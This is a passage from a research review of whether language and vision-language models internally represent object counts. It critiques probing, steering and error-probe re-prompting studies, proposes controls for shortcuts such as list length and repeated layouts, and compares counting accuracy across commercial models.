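Vision-language models offer similar evidence. In *[De|Re]constructing VLMs' Reasoning in Counting*, Alghisi, Roccabruna and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on images with one to nine plain shapes. Accuracy ranged from 20.5% for CLIP to 74.9% for PaliGemma 2. They trained linear classifiers at each layer of three of the better models and concluded that the errors arise mainly in the output layer, which maps a good final representation to the wrong number.

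Fine-tuning only the output layer raised accuracy by up to 21%. The test images differed from the training images in their object positions and their combinations of shape and colour, so the new mapping was not limited to familiar objects. Like Garcia's nine rows, though, the fine-tuned layer is a linear classifier trained on the final vector. The gain shows that the vector contains information about the count that a better output layer could use.

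El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, trained separate probes on the last text token of four vision-language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted the true count, the model's stated count and whether the answer was wrong. Apart from a simple linear regression, the probes for the true count scored above 80% on synthetic images, and they were nearly perfect for Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes for the true count reached their best scores in earlier layers than the probes for the stated count.

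El-Shangiti and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe by extracting the main directions from each probe's weights and measuring their alignment, where 1 means identical and 0 means orthogonal. Alignment was close to 0 for the nonlinear probes and higher for the linear ones. They take this as a sign that the model encodes the true count separately from its answer.

That interpretation needs a baseline, because two nonlinear probes can solve the same task with different weights when their training starts from different random values. The average also includes Qwen3-VL-8B on two image sets where it was right more than 90% of the time, so the labels for the two probes were almost identical there. Comparing two true-count probes trained from different starting values would show how much misalignment to expect when both learn the same thing.

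### Steering with the correct answer

A causal test should change the supposed count and observe the answer. El-Shangiti and colleagues did this with InternVL2-1B. If $y$ is the true count, $\hat y$ the model's first answer and $w_c$ the probe's weight vector for count $c$, they moved the vector at the last prompt token along

$$d=\frac{w_y-w_{\hat y}}{\lVert w_y-w_{\hat y}\rVert}$$

On images with varied shapes and colours, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best strength. On two other sets it rose by 6 to 8 percentage points. Random directions had no effect or made the model worse.

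The probe's directions therefore influence the answer. But the formula includes $y$, the correct label, so the researchers supplied the count the model was supposed to have already. Suppose an image contains six objects and the model answers four. Steering from four towards six corrects the answer, but steering towards eight might produce "eight" just as easily. The experiment would then show that the direction controls the answer, not that the model had a count of six.

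A fair test would use the count that the probe predicts for a new image, without access to the label. Garcia did something similar in language models, using a probe to choose a digit and adding a large bonus to that digit's logit. Accuracy reached 98.7% when only digits counted as answers, but the answer then came from the probe rather than the model.

### Asking again when the answer looks wrong

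The most practical result from El-Shangiti and colleagues uses the error probe. When the probe predicts a mistake, the model receives its earlier answer and a statement that the answer is definitely wrong. For the images with varied shapes and colours, the table compares this method with asking again about every image, and with asking again about as many randomly chosen images as the probe flags.

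| Model | First answer | Flagged images | All images | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 26.5% | 31.8% | 23.5% | 24.0% |
| InternVL2-4B | 34.6% | 50.2% | 50.9% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 71.5% | 72.0% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.3% | 83.8% | 84.3% | 80.3% |

InternVL2-4B's gain of 15.6 percentage points is the largest in the main comparison, but re-prompting the model on every image raised its accuracy slightly more. (In a separate test of other prompts, a prompt that announced a careful recount raised InternVL2-1B's accuracy by 16.7 points on images with one colour and varied shapes.) Across all five image sets, selective re-prompting beat universal re-prompting in 12 of 20 comparisons, did worse in seven and tied in one. Its advantage was clearest for InternVL2-1B, because re-prompting often turned that model's right answers into wrong ones.

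Telling a model that it is wrong also gives it information. With nine possible counts, replacing each wrong answer with a random guess among the other eight would raise InternVL2-1B's accuracy by $(100-26.5)/8\approx 9.2$ points. The actual gain was 5.3 points. InternVL2-4B gained more than the 8.2 points expected from random guessing, but models often miss by only one or two, so guessing near the first answer would do better than guessing at random.

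El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect that error probes on the vision encoder mostly detect crowded images, where mistakes are more common. The same could be true of the error probe on the language model. Testing the probe on images that all contain the same number of objects would remove this shortcut.

### What else the probes could use

In Venkatesh's lists of repeated words, the count equals the list's length and determines the position of the last token, so a probe that recovered only the prompt's length would predict the count perfectly. Venkatesh trained each probe on just 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15, so only the length varied.

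This may also explain why the probes were more accurate on repeated words than on different words in the middle layers of Llama-3.2 1B. Venkatesh suggests that the model encodes the count more cleanly when it answers incorrectly. But lists of different words also vary in content, which makes length harder to predict.

The study includes a list of nine apples and one banana, which has ten words. If a probe trained on repeated apples predicted nine for this list, it would be using more than length. When the words were separated by spaces, all five models gave the wrong number of apples, and Qwen2.5 3B answered 10, as a model that counted words would.

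Even a high $R^2$ may not be enough to identify a count. For lists of 3 to 15 items, the variance of the count is 14, so the probe's typical error is $\sqrt{14(1-R^2)}$. If the errors are roughly normal, rounding the prediction would be correct this often:

| $R^2$ | Typical error | Correct after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 0.20 | 99% |
| 0.98 | 0.53 | 66% |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 45% |
| 0.84 | 1.50 | 26% |

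In Llama-3.2 3B, the $R^2$ at layer 26 was 0.95, so the probe could recover the approximate count but would usually miss the exact one. The last row is for the final layer of Qwen2.5 7B, a model that counted correctly. It must encode the count more precisely than the linear probe could detect, so a low probe score doesn't rule out a usable count.

The length objection applies less to Garcia's passages because passage length and the number of other animals varied independently of the count. But the probes behind the layer-by-layer results used the average vector over all positions that mentioned a cat, so the probe didn't have to identify which tokens to count. Averaging can also make the total recoverable even if no single position holds it. For example, if the vector at each cat mention encodes a running count, the average count is $(n+1)/2$, from which a linear probe can recover $n$.

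This kind of probe already reached an $R^2$ of 0.977 at layer 0, where the network has done very little processing. This objection doesn't apply to the accurate probe on the last prompt token, which had no list of positions. That probe may still have used a simple tally of the word "cat" that attention collects automatically. Asking about dogs in the same passage would show whether the decoded count changes with the question.

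*Counting Circuits* raises a related objection to earlier probing studies on images. It argues that a linear probe can recover the count from simple synthetic images with over 99% accuracy before the language model processes them. When shapes are on a plain background and each occupies one cell, averaging over the image tokens preserves the number of occupied cells. High probe accuracy on such images is therefore weak evidence that the language model counted.

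The objection doesn't rule out that the language model fails to use the count it receives. If the encoder supplies the count and the answer is still wrong, the count may well have been lost between the encoder and the output. But tests on simple images can't show whether the model would find the count when the objects are harder to separate.

Repeated layouts are another possible shortcut. Alghisi and colleagues made 24 versions of each layout in their 2025 test images, with different shapes and colours in the same positions. Unless their cross-validation kept all versions of a layout together, the two thirds of the images used to train a probe would usually have included other versions of each test layout.

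### Controls that would separate the explanations

None of these objections shows that the correct count is absent. They leave open whether the model has a count it could use, or only cues from which a trained probe can calculate one. The following controls would distinguish these possibilities:

1. *Length-matched lists.* Keep every list at 20 words and vary the number of apples from 3 to 15. The last position then no longer reveals the count. Also vary where the apples appear.
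2. *Different questions about the same input.* Ask about cats and dogs in one passage, or circles and squares in one image. A count used for the answer should change with the question when the question comes first.
3. *Held-out layouts.* Train and test on different arrangements, objects and sizes, and match the total covered area across counts.
4. *Control tasks and simple baselines.* Assign an arbitrary number to each layout and train the same probe to predict it. High accuracy on new versions of those layouts would indicate memorisation. Also train probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, since only accuracy above these baselines can reflect what the model learned.
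5. *Interventions without the label.* Swap the supposed count between two inputs that receive the same wrong answer but contain different numbers of items. If the model uses this count, swapping it should affect the answer in the predicted direction. Compare the result with steering towards arbitrary numbers and with equal changes along unrelated directions.

Garcia included some controls of this kind. Probes trained on shuffled labels failed, so the good scores did not come from memorising the training examples. But shuffling also breaks any link between the count and a shortcut such as word frequency, so this control can't rule out the shortcut. Output rows trained on five kinds of object reached 65.2% on three new kinds, which shows some transfer. Rows trained on natural-sounding prompts did not help with the synthetic ones (18.0%, compared with 20.7% before training), which suggests the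 decodable signal depends on the format.

### Leading models and crowded scenes

Many of the failures above come from small models, often in tests that allow no intermediate reasoning. Qwen3-8B itself answered 91% of counting prompts correctly when Garcia used its chat format and let it reason in writing. Current commercial models also count simple objects far better than the small vision-language models.

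Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, published results for nine models in October 2026. The images included up to 60 black dots, photographs of 2 to 10 objects, and denser photographs of 8 to 80 objects. The table shows how often six of the models gave the exact number:

| Model | Dots | 2–10 objects | 8–80 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 88.9% | 52% |
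| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 92.2% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 74.4% | 24% |
| Grok 4.20 | 66% | 74.4% | 22% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% | 66.7% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52% | 62.2% | 11% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at or above 80% accuracy up to about 150 dots. The prompts asked for only a number, but some models could reason before answering. Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 480 hidden reasoning tokens, so its accuracy doesn't show that it can count this well in a single pass. The study did not include the strongest models available by December 2026, which may count better.

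General models can also compete with systems built for counting. On a different set of photographs, *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports an average error of 4.4 objects for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.6 for GPT-5.4, compared with 16.7 for the specialised counter CountGD++. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) likewise concludes that leading vision-language models often match or exceed specialised systems when prompted to locate the objects first.

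Models still struggle with crowded photographs, where their errors look different from those of a model that has the correct total but fails to output it. Jia and colleagues let models place a numbered tag on each object. In the denser photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 28.7% of objects untagged and tagged only 1.8% twice. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, missed 38.1% and tagged 4.4% twice. A model may still internally represent an object it fails to tag, but omissions on this scale suggest that finding and separating the objects is a large part of the problem.

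Probes don't always find the count, either. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on images from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle game. Probes on the vision encoder predicted the number of boxes with only 21–24% accuracy. In a middle layer of the language model, accuracy was 48%, and it rose to 64% after reinforcement learning on the game. The encoder's score hardly changed, so most of the improvement came from how the language model used the image. Even after training, accuracy was far below the near-perfect scores on plain shapes.
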